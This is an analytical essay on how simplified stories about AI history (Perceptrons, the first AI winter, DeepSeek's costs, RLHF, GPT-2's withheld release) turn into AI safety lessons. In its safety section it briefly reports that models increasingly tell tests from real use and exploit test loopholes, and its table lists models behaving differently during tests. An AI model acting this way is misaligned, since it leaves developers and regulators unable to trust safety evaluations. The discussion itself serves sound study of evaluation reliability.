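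The tests and the later accounts could both be right. Programmers care about whether an agent can finish a long job, and a job with many steps can fail at any of them. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work out how much this matters. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and any error ruins the job, the number of steps it can complete with a success rate of s is

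H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets 98% of steps right can complete a job of about 34 steps half the time. At 99% accuracy the length rises to about 69 steps, and at 99.5% to about 138. A test of single steps would show gains of one percentage point and then half a point, which looks like slowing progress, even though the length of job the model can complete doubles each time.

The formula assumes that p stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested how models behave by giving them a list of words, each with a number attached, then naming one word at a time and asking for a running total. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best in one comparison, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 steps. Models, including larger ones, became more likely to make mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes.

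Models trained to reason before answering did not have this weakness. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go, compared with 432 for the next best model. Coding agents can also run their programs and fix what fails, which the formula does not account for. A model that becomes slightly better at noticing its own errors might therefore improve on long jobs by more than the formula predicts.

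Even so, the scores at release are too close together to explain an order of magnitude in this way. If we treat each SWE-bench repair as one step in a larger project, a rise from 77.2% to 80.9% increases the number of repairs a model has an even chance of completing in a row from 2.7 to 3.3, a gain of about 20%. Epoch AI's scores give a rise from 2.0 to 2.7, a gain of about 30%.

The effect on people's habits could still have been much larger, because people use an agent only if they think it is worth the trouble. A programmer might save an hour whenever the agent succeeds but lose two hours untangling the result whenever it fails. With a 60% success rate, she loses an average of 12 minutes per job, so she is better off working alone. With a 70% success rate, she gains 6 minutes, so she starts handing over every job of that kind. A ten-point improvement has changed how she works, and she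 might sincerely say that agents didn't work before and do now.

This is close to what Willison meant by going from often working to mostly working, but one METR result does not fit that description well. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that when METR required success 80% of the time instead of 50%, the model's time horizon fell to 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. If agents had become much more dependable, the 80% time horizon should have risen.

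METR notes that it fits each model's results with a simple curve that has only two parameters, so better performance on very long tasks can lower the estimated 80% time horizon. The figure is therefore a mild objection to the claim about reliability, and settling the question would require a larger set of tasks.

### Six weeks to notice

Willison's review and his later view are easier to reconcile if people need time to find out what a model can do. He had tried Opus 4.5 on the kind of work he already gave to Sonnet 4.5. If both models could do that work, it would not have shown him a difference between them. He had to try something harder to find one, and few people do that during a normal working week.

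Willison and Fowler both say that the Christmas holidays gave many programmers time to experiment with the new models. Woolf started with simple data collection, and each success encouraged him to attempt something more ambitious, until he was rewriting a large machine learning library in another programming language.

The holidays are another possible explanation. Someone who first spent two weeks seriously using a coding agent in December would have been impressed by the newest model, but might have been just as impressed by September's. Their results would also have improved as they practiced giving instructions. Some of the excitement did not last. Willison jokes that he had a short bout of "LLM psychosis" that winter, and he has since abandoned quite a few of the projects he began.

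Researchers could test these explanations while the older models remain available. They could give Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 the same ambitious holiday projects, with the same software, budget and instructions, and ask programmers to judge the results without knowing which model produced them. If Sonnet 4.5 finished most of the projects, their success would owe little to the new model. If it kept failing where Opus 4.5 succeeded, Willison would have been right in January, and his November test would have been too easy to show it.

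## Perceptrons, the first AI winter and DeepSeek as single-cause stories

ChatGPT's success probably had several causes, but a short retelling can include only one or two. Three other well-known stories also leave out causes. In one, a book ended research on neural networks. In another, a critical report brought on the first "AI winter", a period when funding and enthusiasm for AI fell sharply. In the third, a Chinese company matched America's best models for under $6 million. All three stories are partly true, and the true part is usually a fact short enough to quote.

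### What Minsky and Papert proved

Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. In the textbook story, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved in their 1969 book *Perceptrons* that such networks could not do even simple tasks, and research on them stopped. Triple Ampersand (2020) reports a stronger version, in which the book led to an AI winter and "a decade-and-a-half absence of AI research".

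A perceptron has a grid of light sensors. Each unit in the next layer, called an association unit, takes input from some of the sensors and sends a signal to an output unit. The output unit multiplies each signal by a weight, adds up the results, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Training changes only these weights.

Many people remember the book for a problem called exclusive-or. Suppose two inputs connect directly to an output unit, with weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold θ, and the unit should fire only when exactly one input is on. Then

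one input on: w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ

neither on: 0 ≤ θ

so with both on: w₁ + w₂ > 2θ ≥ θ

The unit therefore also fires when both inputs are on, which is wrong. This can be fixed by adding a unit in between that switches on only when both inputs are on, with a negative weight large enough to cancel their signals. Engineers knew this well before 1969. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used the same example and noted that networks with intermediate layers can compute any logical function.

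The book's theorems were about what happens as the grid grows. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) explains one about parity, or whether the number of active points is odd or even. To compute parity, at least one association unit needs a connection to every point, however large the grid. Rosenblatt's Mark I machine had 400 points and allowed each association unit at most 40 connections, so no amount of training could have taught it parity.

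The other theorem concerns connectedness, or whether the active points form a single figure. Here too, the number of connections some unit needs grows without limit as the grid grows. If each unit covers only a small patch, the proof resembles the one for exclusive-or. It uses a figure in two pieces that becomes one piece if either its left end or its right end changes, but stays in two pieces if both change. Either change alone must therefore push the total above the threshold. Because no unit covers both ends, the effects add when both change, so the total is higher still and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as a single piece.

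Both results are correct, but they apply to perceptrons with one layer of adjustable weights, whose units each take input from only part of the grid. Minsky and Papert offered no such proof for networks with more adjustable layers. They gave an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and said confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem.

### A field already in trouble

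Perceptron research was already declining several years before the book came out. In 1962 Rosenblatt published a list of fifteen unsolved problems, including how to train networks with more layers. One of the two he called most baffling was separating a figure from its background, which is closely related to connectedness.

By the mid-1960s, Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford was turning to antennas and signal filters, where its methods worked better. A group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money for neural networks in 1966 and moved to robotics. Rosenblatt could not get funding for a large new machine. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research, which had supported the perceptron, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt was already having this trouble well before *Perceptrons* appeared.

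Other causes contributed too. Growth in American science funding slowed from about 1965, and funders wanted quicker practical results. Digital computers were improving fast. They suited the rival approach that Minsky and Papert favoured, symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay about the dispute, argues that building large neural networks in hardware would have been too expensive anyway.

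Minsky and Papert could still be partly responsible despite the dates, because Minsky had been making many of the same arguments at conferences since the late 1950s. Papert later admitted to "some hostility" behind the research and said that he and Minsky had acted partly because they believed neural networks were wasting money and effort. Olazaran calls *Perceptrons* the last push in a process that was already well advanced.

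It also met little resistance. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied in 1970 that people can't judge parity or connectedness at a glance either. He also complained that Minsky and Papert had treated the single-layer machine, a "temporary handhold", as the final structure. But most of the people who might have joined him had left the field, and Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

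### How the verdict spread to all neural networks

In a later article in Social Studies of Science, Olazaran argues that the official reading, which treated a proof about one kind of network as if it applied to all of them, resulted from the growing authority of symbolic AI. The leading symbolic AI laboratories had most of the money and the best computers, and this reading was useful to their researchers. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the field's founders, cited the absence of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for their own approach.

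Minsky and Papert's own accounts changed as the field did. In Jeremy Bernstein's 1981 New Yorker profile, Minsky said there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons, "but our book put a stop to those". By 1988 neural networks were popular again, and Papert emphasised that more than half of the book reported findings in favour of perceptrons. He blamed the culture of AI for treating the book as proof that neural networks were bad in general.

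The story also suited the researchers who revived neural networks, because it presented their return to an old method as the correction of an injustice. Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?* reproduces an essay in which Papert says he is not a neutral observer. He complains that the standard history gives him a part in a fairytale, which he suspects adds to the excitement about neural networks.

Olazaran did his American interviews in 1989, after the revival, so they have the usual faults of late recollections. The documents from 1961 and 1962 are better evidence. He also began with a theory from the sociology of science that evidence alone never settles a controversy, which made him likely to conclude that authority had settled this one. His own material contains a simpler explanation for the decline, that researchers left because nobody had a good way to train networks with several layers. The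 authority of symbolic AI better explains why the verdict came to cover networks that the book had barely discussed.

### A winter in which membership nearly tripled

The supposed first AI winter lasted from about 1974 to 1980. The usual explanation is a 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council by the mathematician James Lighthill, who opposed funding the more ambitious work on machine intelligence. Reportedly, British support collapsed and American funders became more sceptical.

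In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh looked for signs that the field had shrunk and found that it had grown. SIGART, the special interest group for AI in the main American computing society, had 1,241 members when Lighthill reported in 1973 and 3,500 by mid-1978. It grew by about 23% a year over that period, slightly faster than the rate of about 19% between 1969 and 1973. The society as a whole grew by less than 50% in total from 1969 to 1978.

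Haigh also used Google's counts of words in English-language books. In those books, the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common through the 1970s. Its growth had stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, a period people usually remember as a golden age.

These figures measure interest, which can grow while funding falls. Many SIGART members worked in other fields and thought AI might be useful to them, and some of the books that mentioned AI were attacks on it. So Haigh has good evidence against a general decline but much less evidence about funding.

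Haigh concedes that leading laboratories probably felt any slowdown most. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, had reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, and most of that went to MIT and Stanford. Olazaran reports that American funding for robotics fell significantly in the 1970s, and that the Stanford Research Institute lost its support for Shakey, the robot it had turned to after neural networks. Cuts at a few places could therefore remove a large share of the field's money while hundreds of people elsewhere were taking up AI.

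Researchers from the leading laboratories also gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. Their memories of hard times may be accurate but are not representative of the field.

Lighthill's report is a doubtful cause of the American cuts. In its budget for 1970, Congress had already told the Pentagon to support only research with direct military relevance, and it tightened the rules in 1973 out of concern about military influence on universities. Haigh writes that even in Britain, where people say the report caused funding cuts, the research council commissioned it to justify withdrawing money from a laboratory in Edinburgh. If so, the decision to cut funding was part of the reason for the report.

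No one in 1975 could have called the period the first AI winter, because the name makes sense only after a second one, which came in the late 1980s. Haigh thinks online summaries, including Wikipedia's, have done more than scholarly histories to establish it. The version that blames Minsky and Papert's book for an AI winter fits the record worst, because SIGART's membership roughly doubled in the four years after the book appeared, and the approach Minsky and Papert favoured gained from its rival's decline.

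### Where the $5.6 million came from

DeepSeek released a language model called V3 in December 2024. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training it took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU hour, which puts the training cost at $5.576 million. The report states immediately afterwards that this figure covers only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments on the design, the algorithms and the data.

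The public reaction came a month later, after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. On 27 January 2025, as American technology shares plunged, McKenna (2025) reported in *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* that the company said it had made R1 in two months for under $6 million. Both figures were for V3. The article also quoted the investor Gavin Baker, who pointed out the excluded costs and called the dollar figure wildly misleading, but he too discussed it as the cost of R1.

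R1's own cost became public later, in the supplementary information to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, September 2025). The expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a total of $294,000, again at $2 an hour.

| Stage | Hours on H800 chips | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3, main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3, training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
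| V3, final training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

"Under $6 million" is therefore correct for the official training of both models together, though reporters could not have known that in January. Anyone who now gives $294,000 as the whole cost of R1 leaves out the cost of V3's base model, which R1 was built on.

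Even the combined total is incomplete. DeepSeek prepared for R1 with experiments on a smaller model, using other chips that are not in the table. V3's final training also used an earlier model from the R1 series, and 5,000 hours was probably too little to include making that model.

The figure for V3 is at least plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to estimate that a model of V3's size should need about 2.5 million hours of computing, close to the reported 2.8 million. Its cost estimate was only $2.9 million, mainly because it assumed cheaper computing.

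### Whether V3 was ahead of the trend

A low price is surprising only if prices were not already falling that fast. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argued that V3 was "on-trend at best". He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was about a factor of two behind the best American models of a year earlier. On that basis,

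expected saving = 4 × 2 = 8 times

V3 would be ahead of the trend only if those American models had cost more than 8 × $5.6 million, or about $45 million. Amodei said only that one of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. That probably puts V3 on or behind the trend, but this depends on the baseline, as it did with AlphaGo. The fourfold rate was Amodei's guess. In 2020 his team had published an estimate of 1.68 times a year, which counted only better algorithms. At that rate, V3 would be expected to cost 3.4 times less than the American models, and it would be ahead of the trend if Sonnet had cost more than $19 million.

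Amodei also distinguished the cost of one training run from a company's total spending. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion. At that average price, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would have cost about $41 million to buy.

Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek, and had called for stricter controls on chip exports to China a few weeks earlier. He wrote the essay to defend those controls, and outsiders can't check what Sonnet cost to train. Still, he praised V3's engineering as innovative and correctly attributed the $6 million figure to that model.

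His argument about cost leaves other questions open, because a model can be on trend for cost and still contain a surprising result. A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a copy of the essay on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Amodei was deliberately playing down R1-Zero, which learned to reason through trial and error, without worked examples written by people. During training, its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

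DeepSeek had come close to the best American models, and its final training run had been cheap. But the cost of training was only one reason for the excitement. Baker thought it mattered more that R1 cost 93% less to use than OpenAI's o1. Amodei suspected that people liked seeing R1's reasoning, whereas o1's was hidden. *Reflections on DeepSeek's breakthrough* (2025), a commentary from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also stressed that DeepSeek had made its models openly available.

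### How the qualifications disappear

These stories could spread without anyone lying. The theorems in *Perceptrons*, Lighthill's criticisms and DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure were all easy to quote, but their limits took longer to explain. A writer who wanted to make a point had little reason to include those limits, and later writers who relied on the short version may never have seen them.

DeepSeek's cost shows this best because the original figure is easy to find. In July 2025 a commentary in The Japan Times gave $5.6 million as the cost of R1 and suggested that computing power might matter less than people believed. *Beyond Outlining* (2025), a paper on writing with language models, contains the same mistake about R1 in a passage that is apparently sample output. A language model may therefore have picked up the error from human writing.

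*DeepResearchEval* (2026) describes an automated fact-checker that correctly flagged a statement about V3 for exaggerating the training time a thousandfold. But the fact-checker also labeled the $5.6 million figure a "community-derived estimate" that DeepSeek's paper did not report, although the paper gives it in both a table and the text. *DeepResearchEval* lists this verdict among its correct examples.

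*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, correctly lists the $5.576 million under V3. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) does too, but adds that this was a fiftieth of what comparable models cost. That would put those models at about $280 million each, far more than the few tens of millions that Amodei gave for Sonnet.

DeepSeek's critics also left out a detail about its chips. Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which the United States had banned from export to China. Amodei had said the same in interviews but corrected himself in the essay. The reports had described a mixture of H100s and two weaker types that Chinese companies could buy legally for at least part of the period. Without that detail, smuggling could seem to explain all of DeepSeek's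 success.

An interested party can be right, and often knows more than a neutral one. Interests are easier to detect in the cause a writer emphasises. Two days after the fall in share prices, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use chips more efficiently. Amodei thought DeepSeek was not much shorter of chips than its American rivals, and that the controls now mattered even more. The $5.6 million figure is compatible with both accounts because it reflects how much computing the final run used and doesn't explain why DeepSeek used so little.

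## How these narratives turn into safety lessons

Brookings and Amodei gave opposite advice about export controls based on the same cheap training run. People who work on AI safety argue similarly when they cite AlphaGo, GPT-3 or ChatGPT as a reason to act now. They start with a claim about how a past advance happened, assume future advances will resemble it, and conclude that a certain policy would help.

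If the history is wrong, the policy may address the wrong problem. Suppose a warehouse burns down, and the owner blames a worker's cigarette and bans smoking. If a faulty cable started the fire, the ban will not stop the cable from starting another. The ban may still be a good rule, since cigarettes do start fires, but the owner needs other evidence for it and still has to replace the cable.

An error in a story about AI doesn't prove that the lesson drawn from it is wrong. The lesson may have other support, or the corrected story may favour a different policy.

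### Dangerous abilities may appear without warning

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

The case for acting early is strongest if abilities can appear without warning. Suppose one model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, but its successor can. A government that waits for proof of the danger before acting won't act until the dangerous model already exists.

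People often cite emergent abilities to support this lesson, but in several of the best-known cases, the tests were too crude to detect the early signs of these abilities in smaller models.

Bengio and colleagues also have a reason that doesn't depend on that story. More models now distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This problem doesn't require a sudden jump, since an ability that grew steadily for two years could still surprise everyone if nobody measured it properly.

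The right response depends on why the warning was missing.

| Why nobody noticed the ability earlier | What would help |
|---|---|
| Smaller models had no trace of it | Safeguards that are ready before anyone finds the ability |
| Smaller models had traces of it, but the test was too crude | Finer scoring, larger tests and practice with the test's format |
| The model behaved differently during the test | Tests that resemble real use, and monitoring after release |
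| Nobody thought of testing for it | A wider search, including a study of what users do with the model |

A laboratory that believes abilities never have precursors has little reason to pay for more sensitive tests, even though these may be the cheapest remedy. The evidence supports the claim that a dangerous ability may escape notice, but not the stronger claim that such abilities usually appear without any sign.

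### General ability tends not to jump

Google DeepMind bases part of its safety plan on nearly the opposite lesson. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general ability rises fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort. It does not assume that progress is smooth over time, because if AI systems took over AI research, the effort going into it could grow so fast that progress would look like a jump to people.

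Under this assumption, the company can try its safety methods on current models and fix the flaws it finds before the next models arrive. It can also extend trends to decide which safeguards to build first, without having to protect against arbitrarily powerful systems.

Some jumps would be tolerable if they were not too large, frequent or general. Shah and colleagues argue that the harms they fear most require a model to carry out complex plans reliably. If a model suddenly excelled at one skill, its weaknesses in others would probably still hold it back.

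Shah and colleagues support the assumption with four claims. One is that large jumps are rare in fields where many people work hard on the same goal, because overall progress combines many smaller streams of research. If a hundred equal streams vary independently, their total varies only a tenth as much as a single stream in percentage terms. But the streams may not be independent, because one new training method can improve many skills at once. Epoch AI later found that reasoning models had made a one-off jump on several measures. Shah and colleagues think a new method is unlikely to cause a large jump, but they don't rule it out.

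DeepMind also cites AI Impacts' search for sudden progress, which measured its ten large jumps in years. Approximate continuity, however, concerns jumps relative to inputs. The atomic bomb, for example, was far ahead of the trend in explosives, but it followed an enormous research programme. AI Impacts' list may therefore make the jumps that matter to DeepMind look more common than they are.

Readers can easily forget such details. One member of the forum LessWrong reread AI Impacts' summary after about two years and was surprised by how many jumps it contained. They had remembered the finding as "discontinuities barely happen at all, maybe nukes, and even that's questionable", and did not know where that impression had come from. This is only one person's experience, but their memory can be checked against the original text. Anyone who planned safety work from the remembered version would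 greatly overestimate how strongly history supports continuity.

The second claim is that scores on broad sets of tests rise predictably. Shah and colleagues cite Gadre and colleagues, who predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power needed to train it. They also cite Owen, whose predictions for models with ten times the compute were off by as much as 20 points, so those scores were only loosely predictable. An average can also hide a dangerous change. If a model goes from 0% to 80% on one of 40 tasks and stays the same on the rest, its average rises by only two points.

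Third, they claim that in most reported cases of emergence on a single task, the jump was no more than 50 points. A search of the literature turned up only a few cases in which a model went from chance to above 90% in one step. In the two they describe, training compute had increased roughly tenfold or more.

Shah and colleagues mention that other ways of scoring can make jumps look smooth, but add that relying on those scores may itself be hindsight bias. Researchers may find the smooth measure only after they have seen the jump, too late to warn a company that it was coming.

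The fourth claim is that specific arguments for future jumps are weak. The one they find most convincing is that a model might cross a threshold, such as a level of coherent reasoning that makes many new things possible at once. They expect such effects to be small, because other fields also have thresholds and jumps there are still rare.

Claude Mythos Preview provided a test of these claims a year later. According to Anthropic's figures in The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, the score rose much less, from 66.6% for Opus 4.6 to 83.1% for Mythos Preview.

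The jump in exploits was narrow, so it may count as tolerable under DeepMind's conditions. But a model that writes working exploits could do a lot of damage even if its other skills hardly improved. Whether this was a jump relative to inputs depends on how much more computing and research went into the newer model, which the scores don't measure.

The record reasonably supports step-by-step safety work, if the steps are small and developers test at each one. Developers partly control the size of the steps, since they can train and test intermediate models instead of increasing compute tenfold at once. They have less control after release. Shah and colleagues warn that an outsider could discover a technique that makes a model already in use much more capable, giving its users abilities that nobody has tested for safety.

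### Whether research on RLHF sped up AI

Some people conclude from ChatGPT's success that safety researchers should avoid work that also makes AI more useful to customers. In their account, researchers who worried about AI invented RLHF to make models follow human wishes, and RLHF made ChatGPT a hit, which started a race between companies. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj compares people who feared AI but took key jobs at AI companies with virologists whose research plausibly caused the COVID-19 pandemic.

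Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended the research soon after ChatGPT's launch in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that many researchers had thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human judgements, and that showing this worked would fix basic problems and encourage others to work on the harder ones. He thought RLHF mattered little commercially at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well.

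A critic in the comments found this baffling. They thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and guessed that ChatGPT had sped up AI progress as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have.

Anyone who blames RLHF research for greatly accelerating AI progress has to show that ChatGPT would have failed without RLHF, that ChatGPT's success sped up AI a great deal, and that nobody else would soon have developed RLHF or a good substitute.

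The evidence on whether ChatGPT needed RLHF is mixed. Christiano pointed out that text-davinci-002, trained by imitation, was only modestly worse than text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF. One commenter had found the older model unimpressive in conversation and noticed a clear improvement on the day ChatGPT came out. Others credited the free and convenient chat window.

The critic later cited the aggressive behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, as evidence that a chatbot without RLHF was not commercially viable. But that argument relied on another forum member's guess about how Sydney had been trained. Some people also use the term RLHF for the simpler method behind text-davinci-002, and by that definition customers could already buy an RLHF model months before the craze.

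Christiano and the critic disagreed less about money than it first appeared. The critic put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, counting internal spending by companies such as Google. Christiano was willing to accept the figure of an extra $10 billion, which is 2% to 5% of that total. He estimated that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, very powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. The critic thought the extra money would speed up AI three to five times as much as typical investment, and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

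Christiano and the critic disagreed about whether others would have done the work anyway, which neither could test. Christiano argued that John Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good. The critic replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if someone had persuaded him that RLHF would help sell AI.

A rough calculation shows which disagreement matters most. Take Christiano's upper estimate of four weeks, and suppose there was a 90% chance that ChatGPT would have failed without RLHF and an 80% chance that nobody else would have supplied it in time:

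4 weeks × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 2.9 weeks

Even with probabilities that favour the critic, the estimated acceleration is about three weeks. But a 10% chance that ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward by a year would add about five weeks to the average before those reductions. The dispute therefore depends more on how much ChatGPT sped up the AI race, which is much harder to measure, than on RLHF's contribution to ChatGPT.

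In a footnote added long afterwards, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years, bringing powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. But he called them wild guesses, and he was judging his own work.

The argument that someone else would have invented RLHF also reduces the credit its inventors can claim. One commenter concluded that the work had therefore achieved nothing either way. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, or differently, still matters, which is fair but applies to the harm as well as the benefit.

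The record supports the more modest lesson that safety research can speed up AI and that researchers should count this as a downside. It doesn't justify a general rule against useful safety research, because nobody has shown that the downside was large in this case.

### GPT-2 and the false alarm

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version. In the usual retelling, the company declared GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", released it nine months later, and nothing bad happened. Critics conclude that such warnings are mostly publicity.

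*Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, does not contain the famous phrase "too dangerous to release". OpenAI wrote that it was withholding the model because of concerns about malicious uses, such as fake news, impersonation and spam. It called the decision an experiment and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It also acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped the delay would give people time to discuss the consequences.

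The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay urging the company to publish GPT-2, attributed the phrase "too dangerous" to media coverage of AI research. By 2026 The Decoder was reporting that OpenAI itself had "declared" the model too dangerous to release. That is close to what the company did, but it presents a tentative decision as a confident claim, which makes the later release look like an embarrassing retreat.

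OpenAI's later account also made the staged release of GPT-2 look planned from the start. The February announcement gave no schedule for releasing larger models and promised only further discussion in six months. MIT Technology Review reported that the company revised its position in May, when it adopted a "staged release" of progressively larger versions. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* called this the "original staged release plan".

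OpenAI explained what it had learned in a longer report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). Solaiman and colleagues had watched public forums and found people discussing misuse, but no significant attempts at it. The people discussing it seemed to have little technical skill, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues believed that media attention after the announcement had prompted the discussion, so OpenAI's warning may have created some of the interest in misuse that it was monitoring for. They concluded that the threat from less skilled people was less immediate than they had thought.

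This partly supports the critics, since OpenAI admitted that it had overestimated one of the risks. But the company still had evidence that GPT-2 could cause harm. A partner institute had shown that extremists could adapt it to write propaganda. People also gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version and 6.07 for the one below that. OpenAI was more willing to release the full model because the last increase was small, not because readers found the text unconvincing. The same reasoning could justify every step in a long series of small increases.

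The lack of visible misuse is weak evidence too. The public could not use the full GPT-2 until November, although other groups, including the software company Salesforce, had released their own large language models by then. Solaiman and colleagues could not monitor skilled criminals or government agencies, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. Nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February.

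Some of the feared harms did arrive with later systems. Bengio and colleagues report that people now use AI-generated content for scams, fraud and blackmail, although data on how often this happens are limited. Jack Clark, who helped write the GPT-2 announcement and later co-founded Anthropic, has since compared the decision to trading in financial markets, where someone can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong. Willison (2024) quotes Clark's essay in *GPT-2 five years later*.

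The comparison is reasonable, but it is also convenient for someone who issued the warning, because a warning without a date can always be called early instead of false. OpenAI was right that cheap, convincing text would help people deceive others, but there is little evidence that GPT-2 itself was a serious danger in 2019.

According to The Decoder, Nvidia engineer Chip Huyen thought at the time that the delay achieved little because others could easily replicate the model, but that it might set a useful precedent. Some groups did follow the precedent for a while. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* lists two, Hugging Face and the team behind the GROVER model, that held back their own larger models.

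Staged release can also fail in practice. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer first offered access to a hosted version.

The false-alarm story came back when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus noted that some of the people behind the GPT-2 announcement now worked at Anthropic, and summed up their method as "Scare, hype, release." Such warnings do bring a company attention, so outsiders have good reason to ask for evidence. The digital rights group EFF had similarly complained in 2019 that OpenAI hinted at dangers without backing them up, though it left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-2.

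But Anthropic offered much more evidence for its warning than OpenAI had. The Decoder describes specific flaws that Mythos Preview found, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. What happened with GPT-2 is little help in judging whether those findings are correct or how much damage the flaws could do.

The same applies to more recent warnings. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Readers may dismiss these warnings too quickly if they remember GPT-2 as a hoax, or believe them too easily if they remember it as prophetic. Test results for the unreleased models would be far more useful for judging the warnings than either memory.

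### Counting the warnings that failed

People who look back at an advance often find that someone had predicted it, and conclude that the next warning should be taken seriously. Whether that conclusion is right depends on how many other warnings came to nothing.

Suppose there have been ten jumps in AI, and that someone warned of nine of them in advance. Over the same period people issued 100 warnings, each about a different possible jump. Then

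looking back: 9 of 10 jumps had a warning = 90%

looking forward: 9 of 100 warnings came true = 9%

Both figures are correct. A historian who starts with the ten jumps and searches the archives will find the first, but a government that has just received a warning needs the second. If the government uses 90% instead, it will be far too confident.

A warning that comes true only 9% of the time may still be valuable. Suppose there were 1,000 occasions on which a jump could have happened, including the 100 that somebody warned about, and only one jump occurred on the other 900, a rate of about 0.1%. A jump would then be about 80 times as likely on occasions with a warning as on those without one.

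Estimating the forward-looking figure for real warnings requires counting failures as well as successes. *How prescient was the early AI safety community* (2026) attempts this for important documents written before 2015, using Claude to assess how accurate each document was and which of its predictions were most clearly wrong. Its main conclusion is that Yudkowsky was "simultaneously the most wrong and the most prescient person in the room".

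This is fairer than collecting the best quotations, but the sample isn't random, because a document may be considered important partly because some of its predictions came true. Claude also had hindsight, and people had to rely on its judgement of what vague predictions meant.

### When a precaution doesn't need the story

Someone can accept all these corrections and still favour acting early. A fire extinguisher is worth having even if a story about a past fire is untrue, because it is cheap and a fire could destroy the building. For AI, Grey and Segerie describe the argument that prevention has to come first because humanity could not learn from a catastrophe that ended it. Shah and colleagues likewise think that work on the most severe risks has to begin before there is clear evidence of the AI abilities that would create them.

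The argument can be written as a simple comparison. A precaution is worthwhile if

p × e × H > C

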